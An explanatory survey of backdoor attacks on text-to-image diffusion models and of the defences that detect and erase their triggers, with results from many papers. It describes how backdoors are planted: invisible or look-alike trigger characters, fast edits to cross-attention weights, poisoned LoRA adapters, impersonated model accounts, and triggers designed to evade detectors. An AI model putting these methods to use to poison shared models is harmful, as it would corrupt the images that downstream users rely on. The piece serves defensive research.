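# Erasing backdoors from pretrained image-generation models: prompt triggers, spatial patterns and malicious personalisation

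## What is a backdoored image model, and why try to erase the trigger?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image remains. Companies, universities and hobbyists publish the trained weights as checkpoints, files that anyone can download, adapt and publish again. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the weights and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. The model draws what the prompt describes unless the trigger is present, in which case it draws something the attacker chose in advance, the target.

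Trigger erasure tries to repair a backdoored model by breaking the link between the trigger and its target while preserving the model's other abilities. It grew out of concept erasure, a family of methods that edit a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. Whether these methods work on backdoors depends a good deal on where in the model the link is.

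### One prompt, from text to picture

Stable Diffusion, the openly published model that most of this research uses, generates images from text prompts such as "A dog runs across the field". In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) divide the model into a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a denoiser.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), pads the list to a fixed length and turns it into a set of vectors, the text embedding c. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder works from character codes rather than the shapes on the screen, so two letters that look identical can produce different vectors.

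The picture begins as a block of random numbers. Stable Diffusion does not denoise pixels directly, because that would cost too much computing power. Its autoencoder compresses images into a smaller representation, the latent, and the denoiser works there. In training, the developers take the latent z of a real image and mix in Gaussian noise ε, in an amount that depends on the step t:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

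The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows, so the latent is almost pure noise at late steps. The denoiser ε_θ takes the noisy latent zₜ, the step number t and the text embedding c, and predicts the noise ε. Training reduces the average of ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) − ε‖², the squared gap between predicted and actual noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the denoiser predicts, often for about fifty steps.

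At every step the denoiser in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference between them by a factor s:

ε̃ = ε_θ(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, t, ∅))

So every such model has a response to an empty prompt. Some erasure methods redirect a trigger to that neutral response.

The words reach the picture through the cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, a defence against backdoors, write the operation as

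M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Here the queries Q come from the features of the half-finished image, and the keys K come from the text embedding through a learned matrix W_K. The scaling constant d is the length of a query vector. Each row of M belongs to one position in the picture and holds one weight per token, and the softmax makes each row's weights add up to one. The layer outputs M·V, where the values V also come from the text embedding, through a second matrix W_V. Each position therefore receives a mix of information from the words, weighted by how well each word matches that position.

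The weights for a single token, laid out as an image, form an attention map. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is strong where the dog is taking shape and weak over the grass. The keys and values depend only on the text, so the prompt affects the image through a small set of weights, W_K and W_V. Both attackers and defenders have targeted these matrices. After the last denoising step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the finished latent into an image.

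### What a backdoor does

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) sets out two goals for an attacker. The first is high utility, which means that the model performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs. The second is high specificity, which means that the model reliably produces the target when the input contains the trigger. A backdoor that spoils ordinary pictures is easy to notice, so the attacker, like an honest developer, wants the model to work well.

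Backdoor attacks have several kinds of target. The simplest is one fixed image. In the demonstration by Chou and colleagues, a model trained to generate faces produced the same picture of a cat whenever its input contained a drawing of eyeglasses. A looser target is a class chosen by the attacker, and the model can generate any image in that class. The target can also be a patch, a small picture that appears at a set place in an otherwise normal image. Other attacks swap one object for another, so that a prompt for a dog produces a cat, or impose a style, so that every triggered picture is black and white.

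Triggers are just as varied, and researchers have used look-alike letters, invisible characters, emojis, nonsense words, ordinary phrases and marks added to the starting noise. A backdoor can also generalise beyond the words used to train it. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to turn dogs into cats when a trigger was present, then gave it the trigger with "puppy", a word absent from the backdoor training. The model generated a kitten, so it had apparently learned to exchange one meaning for another.

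*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a prompt's meaning, regardless of its wording. This is a problem for defenders because much of the research on erasure assumes that the trigger is a specific string they can write down and remove.

### Where the link can sit

The earliest attack on text-to-image models, described in *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), altered only the text encoder and left the denoiser unchanged. The altered encoder gave a prompt containing the trigger nearly the same vectors as a different, hidden prompt. The trigger was a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin "o", which looks identical to a reader. With the Cyrillic letter, a request for boats on a lake produced the singer Rick Astley. The hidden prompt could replace the user's text entirely or add a single attribute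 to it. Planting one backdoor took under two minutes.

The denoiser in this attack is clean, so it accurately renders what the corrupted vectors encode. Zhai and colleagues regard this as a limit on the attack, because leaving the diffusion process untouched gives it less power to tamper with the image. The clean denoiser also suggests an easy repair, which is to restore the original encoder if it is still available. This works only for someone who suspects the current encoder and trusts the replacement.

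*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind T2IShield) planted a backdoor in cross-attention, the next place along the path. It changed the matrices that produce the keys and values so that a trigger phrase produces the vectors that the target used to produce. The denoiser then receives "speed limit sign" when the user types "stop sign". The edit changed 2.2% of the model's parameters, needed no training data and took about a second on a consumer graphics card. The attack success rate reached 100% in the best case. A trigger can consist of everyday words, such as "beautiful cat", and *EvilEdit* protected "beautiful" and "cat" separately so that each kept its meaning outside the phrase.

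The EvilEdit attack adapts methods for editing concepts in image models, including Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which other researchers use for erasure. Struppek and colleagues likewise pointed out that their backdoor procedure could make an encoder forget phrases tied to nudity or violence. Attackers and defenders both make the model treat one piece of text as if it were another, but an attacker maps a harmless phrase to a hidden target, while a defender maps the trigger to nothing.

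Zhai and colleagues put their backdoor, BadT2I, in the denoiser, which learns to respond differently to the trigger while the text encoder stays clean. Their trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character that the encoder still processes. The pixel attack placed a 128 by 128 pixel patch in the upper left of the image. The object attack replaced dogs with cats or motorbikes with bicycles, and the style attack produced black-and-white photographs, watercolours or oil paintings. The patch was the easiest to teach, taking 2,000 training steps compared with 8,000 for the other two.

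The attention maps show what the trigger does inside the denoiser. In the pixel attack, the trigger's attention is concentrated on the region where the patch appears. In the dog-to-cat attack, it is concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog. In the style attack, it spreads across the whole picture. A defender who uses attention maps to repair the model therefore has a concentrated signal in some attacks and a diffuse one in others.

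Fine-tuning a full model takes a lot of compute, so many people instead share LoRA adapters, which are small files of weight changes that load on top of a base model. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) trained a backdoor into such an adapter for Stable Diffusion v1.4 while keeping the text encoder frozen. It tested ten text triggers on a dataset of faces and one of 833 captioned Pokémon pictures. The made-up word "mignneko" worked well on both. "Anonymous" worked on the faces but did badly on the Pokémon.

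The frozen encoder explains this. If adding the trigger barely changes a caption's embeddings, the denoiser receives nearly the same input for triggered and clean prompts, so it produces the target about equally often for both. Chou and colleagues measured the similarity between a caption's embeddings with and without the trigger, and found that the backdoor became less precise as that similarity rose. An attacker who leaves the encoder unchanged therefore needs a trigger that already produces a distinct change in the embeddings.

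These prompt attacks date from 2022 to 2024 and target Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser is a U-Net, a type of convolutional network. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) have since planted backdoors in FLUX too, a later model whose denoiser is a transformer.

### When the trigger is in the noise

The first backdoors in diffusion models hid the trigger in the starting noise rather than in text. BadDiffusion (Chou et al., 2022) targeted models that generate images, such as random faces, from noise alone. This noise normally has an average of zero at every pixel. The attacker shifts that average by a faint image, such as a pair of eyeglasses, and trains the denoiser to turn the shifted noise into the target image. The attack worked with 5% of the training data poisoned.

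Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, used a similar idea with a wider choice of targets. Their triggered noise has the form

x = (1 − γ)δ + γε

where δ is the trigger image, ε is ordinary noise and γ, between zero and one, sets the mixture. At γ = 1 the trigger vanishes, and at smaller values it shows more strongly. The target could be a class the model already knew, a class from outside its training data, or one particular picture. On a dataset of celebrity faces the attack reached a success rate of up to 96.9% for a known class. For outside classes the rate was always above 98%.

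The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) distinguishes BadDiffusion, whose trigger is a small pattern, from TrojDiff, whose trigger is an entire image of Hello Kitty. This contrast holds for the examples the survey shows, but Chen and colleagues also tested TrojDiff with a small white square in the corner of the noise. The triggers in these early papers were all visible to anyone who looked at the input. *TooBad* (2026) instead uses an algorithm to optimise a trigger to be hard to notice and blends it into the whole input, so defenders can no longer count on seeing it.

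Noise triggers are harder to deliver than a stray character in a prompt, because an ordinary program generates the starting noise itself. To use a noise trigger, an attacker must control how that noise is generated or supply an image for the model to work on, such as a damaged photograph to fill in.

The term "spatial pattern" can refer to either the output or the trigger of an attack. In BadT2I's pixel attack, a text trigger makes the model put a patch in the corner of the picture. In BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, the trigger is a spatial pattern in the starting noise, and the output can be anything. Defences against one kind of attack do not carry over easily to the other. To stop the pixel attack, a defender has to break the link between a string of characters and a region of the image. Noise attacks have no trigger word to erase, so the defender must change how the denoiser responds to unusual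 starting noise. Wang and colleagues note in *T2IShield* that a detector that looks for tampered noise finds nothing when the trigger is a word, because the noise is then normal.

### How a backdoored checkpoint reaches its users

Training a large image model takes an enormous dataset, such as the LAION-5B collection of image–text pairs, and more computing power than most people can afford, so they start from a published checkpoint. In 2022, Chou and colleagues gave the example of Waifu Diffusion, which its makers fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion and then released. Someone may fine-tune that model again, merge it with another, add a few LoRA adapters and upload the result to Hugging Face or Civitai, two popular model-sharing sites. By then several people have changed the weights, and whoever downloads the model may know none of them.

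An attacker can enter at any link in this chain. The simplest way is to take a clean model, plant a backdoor and publish the result as an improvement or a copy. The EvilEdit team illustrated the copy with an account called "runwaym1", ending in the numeral one, which imitates "runwayml", the account that hosted a version of Stable Diffusion. Zhai and colleagues describe a company that pays an outside firm to train its model and gets back one with a backdoor. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* that an attacker can also use personalisation, which teaches a model a new subject or style from a handful of images.

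A trigger can get into a prompt in several ways. Sometimes the attacker is also the user and wants a model that passes inspection but produces forbidden pictures on demand. When the victim is someone else, Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool offering to improve the user's wording could insert a look-alike letter. If the trigger is made of ordinary words, such as "stop sign", people will type it themselves. The EvilEdit paper gives the example of a company that generates pictures of stop signs to train a traffic-sign recogniser. The backdoored model produces speed limit signs instead, nobody inspects them, and the recogniser learns from the wrong pictures.

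Much of the concern about backdoors comes from how people reuse pretrained models. Struppek and colleagues observe that applications usually take a pretrained text encoder and use it without fine-tuning, so a backdoor there does not have to survive further training. The experiments show how an attacker could exploit this reuse, but they do not measure how many poisoned checkpoints are in circulation.

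A backdoor in the denoiser can survive fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the patch backdoor for 10,000 steps on ordinary captioned images, as a user might when adapting a downloaded model. They then measured the mean squared error between the patch region of triggered images and the attacker's patch, where a low value means the patch is still there. The error was 0.068, which they counted as a surviving backdoor. Fine-tuning a checkpoint for another purpose therefore can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, and people who download the adapted model can get the backdoor too.

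### What the defender has to work with

The downstream defender is anyone who has downloaded a checkpoint and wants to use or share it safely. Because defenders have the weights, they can inspect the attention maps and edit any layer, which someone who reaches a model only through a website cannot do. But they usually have neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the same model to compare with, and they have no reason to know the trigger.

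Defence papers differ in what they assume the defender has and knows. In *T2IShield*, Wang and colleagues assume a defender who can read and patch the weights but does not know whether the model has a backdoor. In *Sealing The Backdoor*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) also give the defender the weights, but not the training data or the clean model, and they assume that the defender knows the trigger. They report that their method remains fairly effective with only part of the trigger phrase, and they consider it reasonable to expect partial knowledge in practice. That is debatable when the trigger is an invisible character or a single foreign letter, which a user has no reason to notice. If a method depends on knowing the trigger, someone still has to find the trigger first.

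Retraining from scratch would remove the backdoor, but it would require the work that downloading a checkpoint was meant to avoid. A less demanding option is to fine-tune the model on triggered prompts paired with the correct, unpoisoned images. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues test this as a comparison but call it largely impractical, because the original clean images are typically unavailable. Discarding the checkpoint is sensible if it is a plain copy of a well-known base model, but a poor choice if its value lies in months of adaptation by other people, particularly when the backdoor is only suspected.

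In the second part of their fine-tuning experiment, Zhai and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the trigger inserted into some of the captions, next to ordinary images without the patch. When they put the trigger at the beginning of the caption, where the attack had placed it, the error rose quickly to the level of a clean model, meaning that the backdoor was gone. When they inserted it at random positions, the backdoor faded gradually. Without the trigger, the backdoor had still worked after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. These results explain much of the interest in triggers, and the researchers concluded that recovering the trigger and its position was a promising basis for defence.

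### Erasing the trigger or erasing the target

A defender could break the link by erasing either the trigger or the target. Suppose that an invisible character in the prompt turns dogs into cats. Erasing the target, "cat", with an ordinary concept-erasure method might stop the attacker's cat from appearing, but every legitimate request for a cat would fail too, and the triggered prompt would not necessarily go back to producing a dog. If the target were a black-and-white style, the user would lose black-and-white photographs. If it were a patch containing an arbitrary drawing, there would be no name to give the concept-erasure method.

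Target erasure may also fail to remove the target concept. Braun and colleagues found that a backdoor can still produce an erased concept, because erasure removes the routes to the concept that the defender knows about but not the trigger's secret route.

Trigger erasure leaves the model able to draw cats but removes the invisible character's effect. In *T2IShield*, Wang and colleagues treat the trigger as a concept and align its representation with that of the empty prompt, so that it contributes nothing and does not disturb the words around it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues consider erasure successful if, for any prompt s and trigger ρ, the model gives nearly the same output for s with ρ added as for s alone. Because the attacker kept the poisoned model good on clean prompts, its own output for s can serve as the correct answer, and the defender needs no clean copy of the model.

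For an invisible character or a nonsense word, both definitions lead to the same repair, which should take nothing away from the user. They become troublesome when the trigger has a meaning of its own. The *T2IShield* experiments include "coffee" and "latte" among the triggers. If a defender thoroughly maps "latte" to the empty prompt, the model may no longer draw a latte for people who want one. They need the word's old meaning restored, but the poisoned weights may not contain it in usable form. The problem is larger when the trigger is a general idea, as in the semantic attack of 2026, because erasing the trigger would mean erasing a concept.

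### How researchers score attacks and repairs

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered prompts that yield the attacker's target. A high ASR means the backdoor works, so a high ASR after a repair means the repair failed. Papers differ in how they decide whether an image counts as the target. Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each type of backdoor to recognise tampered pictures, whereas *VillanDiffusion* counted an image as a hit when its pixel error against the target fell below a threshold. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single rate could describe attacks on text-driven generators and also measured similarity between embeddings. ASR figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

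Removal accuracy is the share of the same triggered prompts that produce a clean image after the repair. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues computed it on 100 prompts, so each image changes the score by one percentage point. People judged whether the patch or style was still visible. Neither measure is enough on its own, because a repair can suppress the target but leave an image that has little to do with the prompt. *T2IShield* therefore adds a stricter test that compares the repaired model's output with what a harmless prompt would have produced.

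Two other scores measure general image quality. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses an image-recognition network to extract features from large sets of generated and real images, then compares the statistics of those features; lower is better. CLIP-IQA rates each image by whether CLIP places it closer to a description such as "good photo" or to its opposite; higher is better. Researchers use both to check whether a backdoor or its removal has damaged the model.

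The BadT2I results show that FID is a poor test for a backdoor. Zhai and colleagues computed it on 10,000 ordinary captions, and the clean model scored 12.97.

| Target | FID on clean prompts | ASR with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 13.00 | 97.8% |
| Patch: line-drawn face | 13.30 | 88.5% |
| Patch: letter M | 13.44 | 98.8% |
| Dog becomes cat | 12.75 | 65.8% |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 12.95 | 73.0% |
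| Black-and-white photo | 13.16 | 75.7% |
| Watercolour | 13.25 | 60.1% |
| Oil painting | 13.16 | 64.9% |

None of the eight backdoored models scores more than half a point worse than the clean one, and the two object-swapping models score slightly better. In both papers, Chou and colleagues assume that a careful user will check a downloaded model with FID or a similar score and accept it if the result matches the publisher's claim. All eight would probably pass, because the test uses ordinary captions, and a backdoored model responds to those normally.

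## How can a defender find a trigger that nobody has disclosed?

Most methods for erasing a trigger need at least part of the trigger as an input. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that erasing the wrong words can make the model lose the concepts those words stand for. So the defender has to notice that some prompt sets off strange behaviour and then work out which of its words causes it.

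T2IShield (Wang et al., 2024) was the first defence to combine these steps for text-to-image models. It checks each prompt for signs of a trigger, searches suspicious prompts for the word responsible, and passes that word to a concept-erasure method.

### What a trigger does to the attention maps

Wang and colleagues compared the attention maps of ordinary and triggered prompts and found that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. They called this the assimilation phenomenon. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog on a beach beside a red boat, but the trigger forces the model to draw one fixed picture of a cat. To produce the cat, the trigger has to suppress the words "dog", "beach" and "boat". Those words then have no regions of their own in the image, and all the maps end up with much the same shape.

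The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures how much the maps differ from one another. It averages each token's map over fifty denoising steps, which gives one map M⁽ⁱ⁾ for each of the L tokens, and then computes

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

where M̄ is the mean of all the maps and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the words attend to different places, F is large. If the trigger has assimilated them, F is small, and the test flags any prompt with F below 2.5, the threshold that worked best in the experiments.

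A single number measures how widely the maps are spread but captures little of how they vary together, so the second test uses their covariance. It flattens each map into a vector, compresses the vector to twenty dimensions, and computes the covariance matrix across the prompt's tokens. It then takes the matrix logarithm, which makes the matrix suitable for linear methods, and applies a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 ordinary prompts, so a defender needs examples of backdoors to use this test.

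They then tried both tests on triggers and targets that were not in the training set. Half the triggers came from Rickrolling, Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder, and half from VillanDiffusion, which hides its backdoor in a LoRA adapter. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the test flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

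| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Frobenius norm | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

Averaged over the two attacks, the F1 score was 86.5% for the Frobenius test and 88.9% for the covariance test. The weakest result was precision on VillanDiffusion. Wang and colleagues explain that a Rickrolling trigger gives the other words' maps its own shape and intensity, while a VillanDiffusion trigger leaves the intensity varying from word to word, as in an ordinary prompt.

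These averages overstate how well the tests would work in practice. If triggered and ordinary prompts were equally common, the VillanDiffusion figures imply that the Frobenius test flagged about half of the ordinary prompts and the covariance test nearly a quarter. Triggers would be far rarer in real traffic. If one prompt in a thousand were triggered, the covariance test would raise about 250 false alarms for each real one. That would be intolerable in a filter that blocks prompts, but it is less serious in T2IShield, where a second stage checks every alarm.

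### Halving the prompt

The second stage is a binary search. It assumes that if a trigger controls the picture, any piece of the prompt containing the trigger will produce nearly the same picture. For example, suppose "latte" triggers a fixed picture of a cat in the eight-word prompt "a quiet harbour with latte under evening clouds", where each word counts as one token.

1. The model draws the full prompt. The result is the cat, which becomes the reference picture.
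2. The search tries the first half, "a quiet harbour with". The model draws a harbour, which does not match the reference, so the search moves to the other half.
3. "Latte under evening clouds" produces the cat. The search keeps these four words and discards the rest.
4. "Latte under" produces the cat again, leaving two words.
5. "Latte" alone produces the cat. Only one word is left, and the search returns it as the trigger.

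The search needed four pictures besides the reference. It would have needed six if the trigger had been "clouds", because it would have tested the wrong half first every time. Testing the words one by one could take eight. The saving grows with prompt length, since a 64-token prompt needs at most twelve extra pictures, while testing each token separately could take 64.

Wang and colleagues counted two images as a match if their CLIP similarity was above 0.85. If neither half of a prompt produced a match for the reference image, they treated the alarm as false. This procedure reached an F1 score of 86.4% on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts. It took about 39 seconds per prompt on a consumer graphics card that needed 14 seconds to generate one image, so it is too slow to run on every prompt. The two attention tests add only about a hundredth of a second each once the attention maps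 exist.

The rule for dismissing false alarms can also dismiss real ones. EvilEdit's trigger can be a phrase such as "beautiful cat". The search first splits the prompt "a photo of beautiful cat on a sofa" between those two words. Neither half contains the whole trigger or reproduces the reference, so the search discards a correct alarm. A different first cut would only delay the error, because Wang and colleagues set the search to continue until a single token remained, which would eventually split the phrase.

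A trigger that changes only part of the picture causes a different failure. If it turns a dog into a cat but leaves the harbour and clouds unchanged, the half of the prompt containing the trigger will produce a cat in some other setting. That picture may be too unlike the reference to pass the threshold, even though the backdoor worked.

### Other signs of a trigger

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) detects triggers from the generated images alone, so it needs no access to the model's weights. It appends an unrelated phrase to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", generates an image, and repeats this with other phrases. The images from an ordinary prompt change noticeably with the phrase, whereas a prompt containing a trigger keeps producing the target image. UFID converts the images into vectors, measures the similarity of every pair, and flags the prompt if the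 images are too similar overall.

UFID's AUROC averaged 89% on text-to-image models, with about 95% on VillanDiffusion and 82% on a backdoor planted through personalisation. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when an attacker's targets are as varied as ordinary pictures, as they are in BadT2I.

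A defender can also disrupt a trigger without finding it. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that slightly alters the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. It swaps words for synonyms, translates some of them, replaces foreign look-alike letters with Latin ones, and introduces small spelling errors. "White cat" may become "white gato", and "beautiful car" may become "beautful car". The model can usually still follow the request, but the prompt no longer contains the exact string that the attacker trained it to respond to.

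This simple treatment reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero for Rickrolling and for backdoors planted by textual inversion, which stores the backdoor in a learned word vector. For VillanDiffusion, the rate fell only to 28% or 30%, depending on the trigger. The treatment protects a running service but does not identify the trigger, so an erasure method still has no target. Chew and colleagues found that it slightly improved FID on ordinary captions, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, call it impractical because it badly degrades ordinary images.

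In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), Zhai, Li and colleagues pointed out that T2IShield and UFID both rely on the trigger dominating the picture, so that the other words hardly matter. This holds when the target replaces the whole image, but not when it is a patch, a style or one object, because the rest of the prompt still shapes the rest of the picture.

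Their detector, NaviT2I, measures how strongly each word affects the denoiser's neurons. It replaces one word at a time with a blank padding token, ignoring common words such as "the", and runs a single denoising step. For the k-th word it computes

Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖

where c is the original prompt, cₖ is the prompt with that word blanked out, δ is the total change in neuron activation across the layers, and T is the text encoder. Dividing by the change in the text embedding matters because an important word should affect the neurons more than a trivial one. A trigger stands out by having too large an effect for its apparent meaning. NaviT2I compares the highest value in the prompt with the average of the lower ones, and flags the prompt if the ratio is unusual by the standard of ordinary prompts. It needs no examples of attacks.

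One step is enough because the prompt has most of its influence at the start of generation. Zhai and colleagues showed this by switching between a triggered and an untriggered prompt partway through. The final picture matched the prompt the model received in the early steps, even when it received the other prompt for more of the process.

NaviT2I had an average AUROC of 96.3% across eight versions of five attacks, compared with 66.2% and 78.0% for T2IShield's two tests and 69.3% for UFID. It was weakest on EvilEdit, at 85.5%, and on a version of BadT2I whose trigger was a whole sentence, at 89.7%. It took 1.2 seconds per prompt, while T2IShield took 7.4 seconds because it must finish denoising to collect its attention maps, and UFID took 33 seconds to generate four images. NaviT2I also runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer. Its AUROC on that model was 99.9% for the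 version of the Rickrolling attack that replaces the whole prompt and 82.8% for the version that changes an attribute. T2IShield could not run on that model because it depends on the U-Net's attention maps.

### Backdoors that leave the attention maps alone

The assimilation phenomenon occurs in some attacks but not others. In *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in diffusion models, it appears clearly when VillanDiffusion produces a fixed image and is absent when EvilEdit replaces one object. The words around the object keep distinct attention maps because replacing the object doesn't require changing them. With the patch trigger in BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, the remaining words can also still shape their own regions of the image. Chew and colleagues found no assimilation in textual inversion either.

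An object swap may still leave a narrower clue. If the backdoor replaces a dog with a cat, the attention map for "dog" falls on the cat, and *BackdoorDM* suggests looking for such mismatches between a word and the region it attends to.

Zhang and colleagues, who include the developers of T2IShield, designed the backdoor in *Trigger without Trace* to evade both the attention tests and UFID. The trigger is the grammatical structure of a sentence, so no individual word reveals it. The attack succeeded on 97.5% of triggered prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged.

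| Model | Frobenius test | Covariance test | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 88.75% | 78.75% | 64.25% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.75% | 93.75% | 86.25% |
| BadT2I | 10.00% | 6.00% | 40.50% |
| EvilEdit | 4.00% | 1.00% | 4.00% |
| Grammatical trigger | 3.00% | 0.50% | 0.75% |
| Original Stable Diffusion | 9.64% | 6.34% | 15.42% |

The last two attacks score below the original model, which has no backdoor, so these detectors rate their triggered prompts as less suspicious than ordinary prompts. The EvilEdit result is in some ways more worrying, because EvilEdit was not designed to defeat these tests and evades them simply because it changes one object.

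The T2IShield developers responded by tracking how attention changes during generation, since an average over fifty steps hides the order of events. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) track attention to the marker that the tokeniser places at the end of every prompt, which summarises the whole text. As the picture forms, attention moves from this marker towards the important words, but it moves away more slowly when the prompt contains a trigger. Their better version, DAA-S, also models how the attention maps influence one another, and averaged an AUROC of 87.67% over five attacks, including the grammatical one.

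Later detectors provoke the model to see how it reacts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, multiply the attention scores by factors from 0.2 to 20 before the softmax, which makes the model's attention artificially vague or artificially sharp. Their detector, SET, records how far the output of the cross-attention layers shifts. It learns the usual pattern of shifts from 1,000 ordinary prompts and flags any prompt that falls too far from it. They compared SET with the earlier detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with these AUROCs:

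| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Grammatical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius | 99.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 36.3% | 40.9% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| UFID | 37.4% | 99.9% | 28.7% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| DAA-S | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |

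An AUROC of 5.5% is far worse than guessing, because the covariance test ranked almost every pair of prompts the wrong way round. A defender could reverse the test, but the reversed version would fail on Rickrolling, and the defender does not know which attack to expect. Despite SET's score of 92.9%, its accuracy on the grammatical trigger was only 64.9%, where guessing gives 50%. It ranked the prompts well but set the threshold between normal and suspicious in the wrong place, and a working filter has to set that threshold without seeing any triggered prompts.

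The figures vary widely between teams. On BadT2I, the covariance test scores 99.8% here, but Zhai and colleagues measured 62.1% in the NaviT2I experiments, and Zhang and colleagues found that it caught 6% of triggered prompts. UFID's AUROC on the full-prompt version of Rickrolling was about 90% in its developers' tests and 72.9% in the NaviT2I comparison. All these teams used Stable Diffusion v1.4, and most were comparing their own detector with rivals. The ranking of detectors on any single attack is therefore uncertain. There is better evidence that object swaps and grammatical triggers are hard to detect, because several teams found this.

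### From a suspicious prompt to the exact words

SET can reject a prompt, but it does not identify the trigger, which a defender also needs for erasure. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, a detector that does both. It uses a small model, trained on ordinary prompts, to predict how the attention, the latent and the predicted noise will change from one step to the next. NDDL flags a prompt as suspicious if the actual changes differ too much from the prediction.

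NDDL then tries several replacements for each word, all carrying little meaning, and takes the median drop in the suspicion score. If replacing a word makes the score drop sharply, that word is probably part of the trigger. Using several replacements guards against one that happens to interact with the backdoor. The method doesn't depend on the picture staying the same, so it avoids the main weakness of T2IShield's binary search.

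The most useful measure for a defender who plans to erase a backdoor is exact recovery, the share of triggered prompts in which the method identifies every token of the trigger. For single-token triggers, T2IShield achieved 86.8%, NaviT2I 96.8% and NDDL 98.8%. For a whole-sentence trigger, the figures fell to 73.8%, 81.5% and 89.2%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a Rickrolling trigger, NDDL achieved 87.5% and NaviT2I 75.5%.

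The sentence results suggest that a defender will often recover only part of a long trigger, so it matters whether an erasure method can work from a fragment. Li and colleagues did not test NDDL on the grammatical trigger, where replacing words one at a time might reveal nothing because the sentence would keep its structure. Their comparison also gives T2IShield an unusually high AUROC of 85.8% on EvilEdit, whereas the SET and NaviT2I comparisons put it close to chance or below.

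The detectors also differ in which steps they use. NaviT2I uses the first step, while NDDL works best on the middle steps and worst on the early ones. Both choices may be right, since the two measure different quantities, but a detector that checks only one point in the process can miss a backdoor that acts at another. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues attribute NaviT2I's AUROC of 65.8% on a backdoor planted with DreamBooth to the backdoor's disturbance coming later in the process.

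### Screening prompts and certifying a model

All these detectors examine a prompt that somebody has already typed. Wang and colleagues designed T2IShield for a model in use, and the later methods are meant for the same setting. A company that runs an image service can screen users' prompts as they arrive, block the suspicious ones and collect them for analysis. The first triggered prompt it catches may be enough to identify the trigger and erase it.

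Someone who wants to approve a checkpoint before releasing it has the weights but none of the attacker's prompts. Even if they run thousands of ordinary captions through NaviT2I or NDDL without an alarm, the model may still have a backdoor triggered by an invisible character that none of the captions contained. Prompt screening also leaves the weights unchanged, so the next person to download the model gets the backdoor without the filter.

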